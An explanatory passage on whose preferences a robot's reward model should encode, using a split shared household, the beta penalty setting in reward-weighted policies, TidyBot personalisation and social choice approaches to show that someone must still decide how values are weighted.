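Even a perfectly accurate reward has to reflect someone's norm. Suppose 60% of the people in a shared house want a robot to serve guests before residents, and 40% want the reverse. Better data would give a more precise measure of this disagreement, but someone would still have to decide whom the robot should serve first.

A developer might try to avoid the choice by training a reward model on everyone's preferences. The exponential formula implies that a robot with a neutral starting policy would then serve guests first 60% of the time at β = 1. At β = 10, where the penalty for moving away from that policy is ten times weaker, it would do so 98% of the time. The setting of β would therefore determine how often the robot followed the minority's preference, even if nobody had intended that.

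Separate rewards for each country wouldn't represent everyone's values either, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues found people with clearly different values in every country they surveyed. The researchers describe several possible responses, including personalisation and methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Each still requires someone to decide whose preferences count and how much.

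Personalisation works best when a choice affects only the person making it. Members of a household may disagree about where a vase belongs, and TidyBot would follow whichever of them typed the examples. They might also agree on something unfair, such as having the robot give all the cleaning jobs to the daughters. A reward based on their preferences would then teach the robot the stereotype, but one that required equal treatment would go against the household's wishes.

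Gaebler and colleagues say that editable criteria make such decisions visible but don't determine which values should take priority. A developer could choose the weights alone or with the people affected. In the shared house, involving them would mean asking the residents before training how to divide the turns, instead of letting β determine the split.
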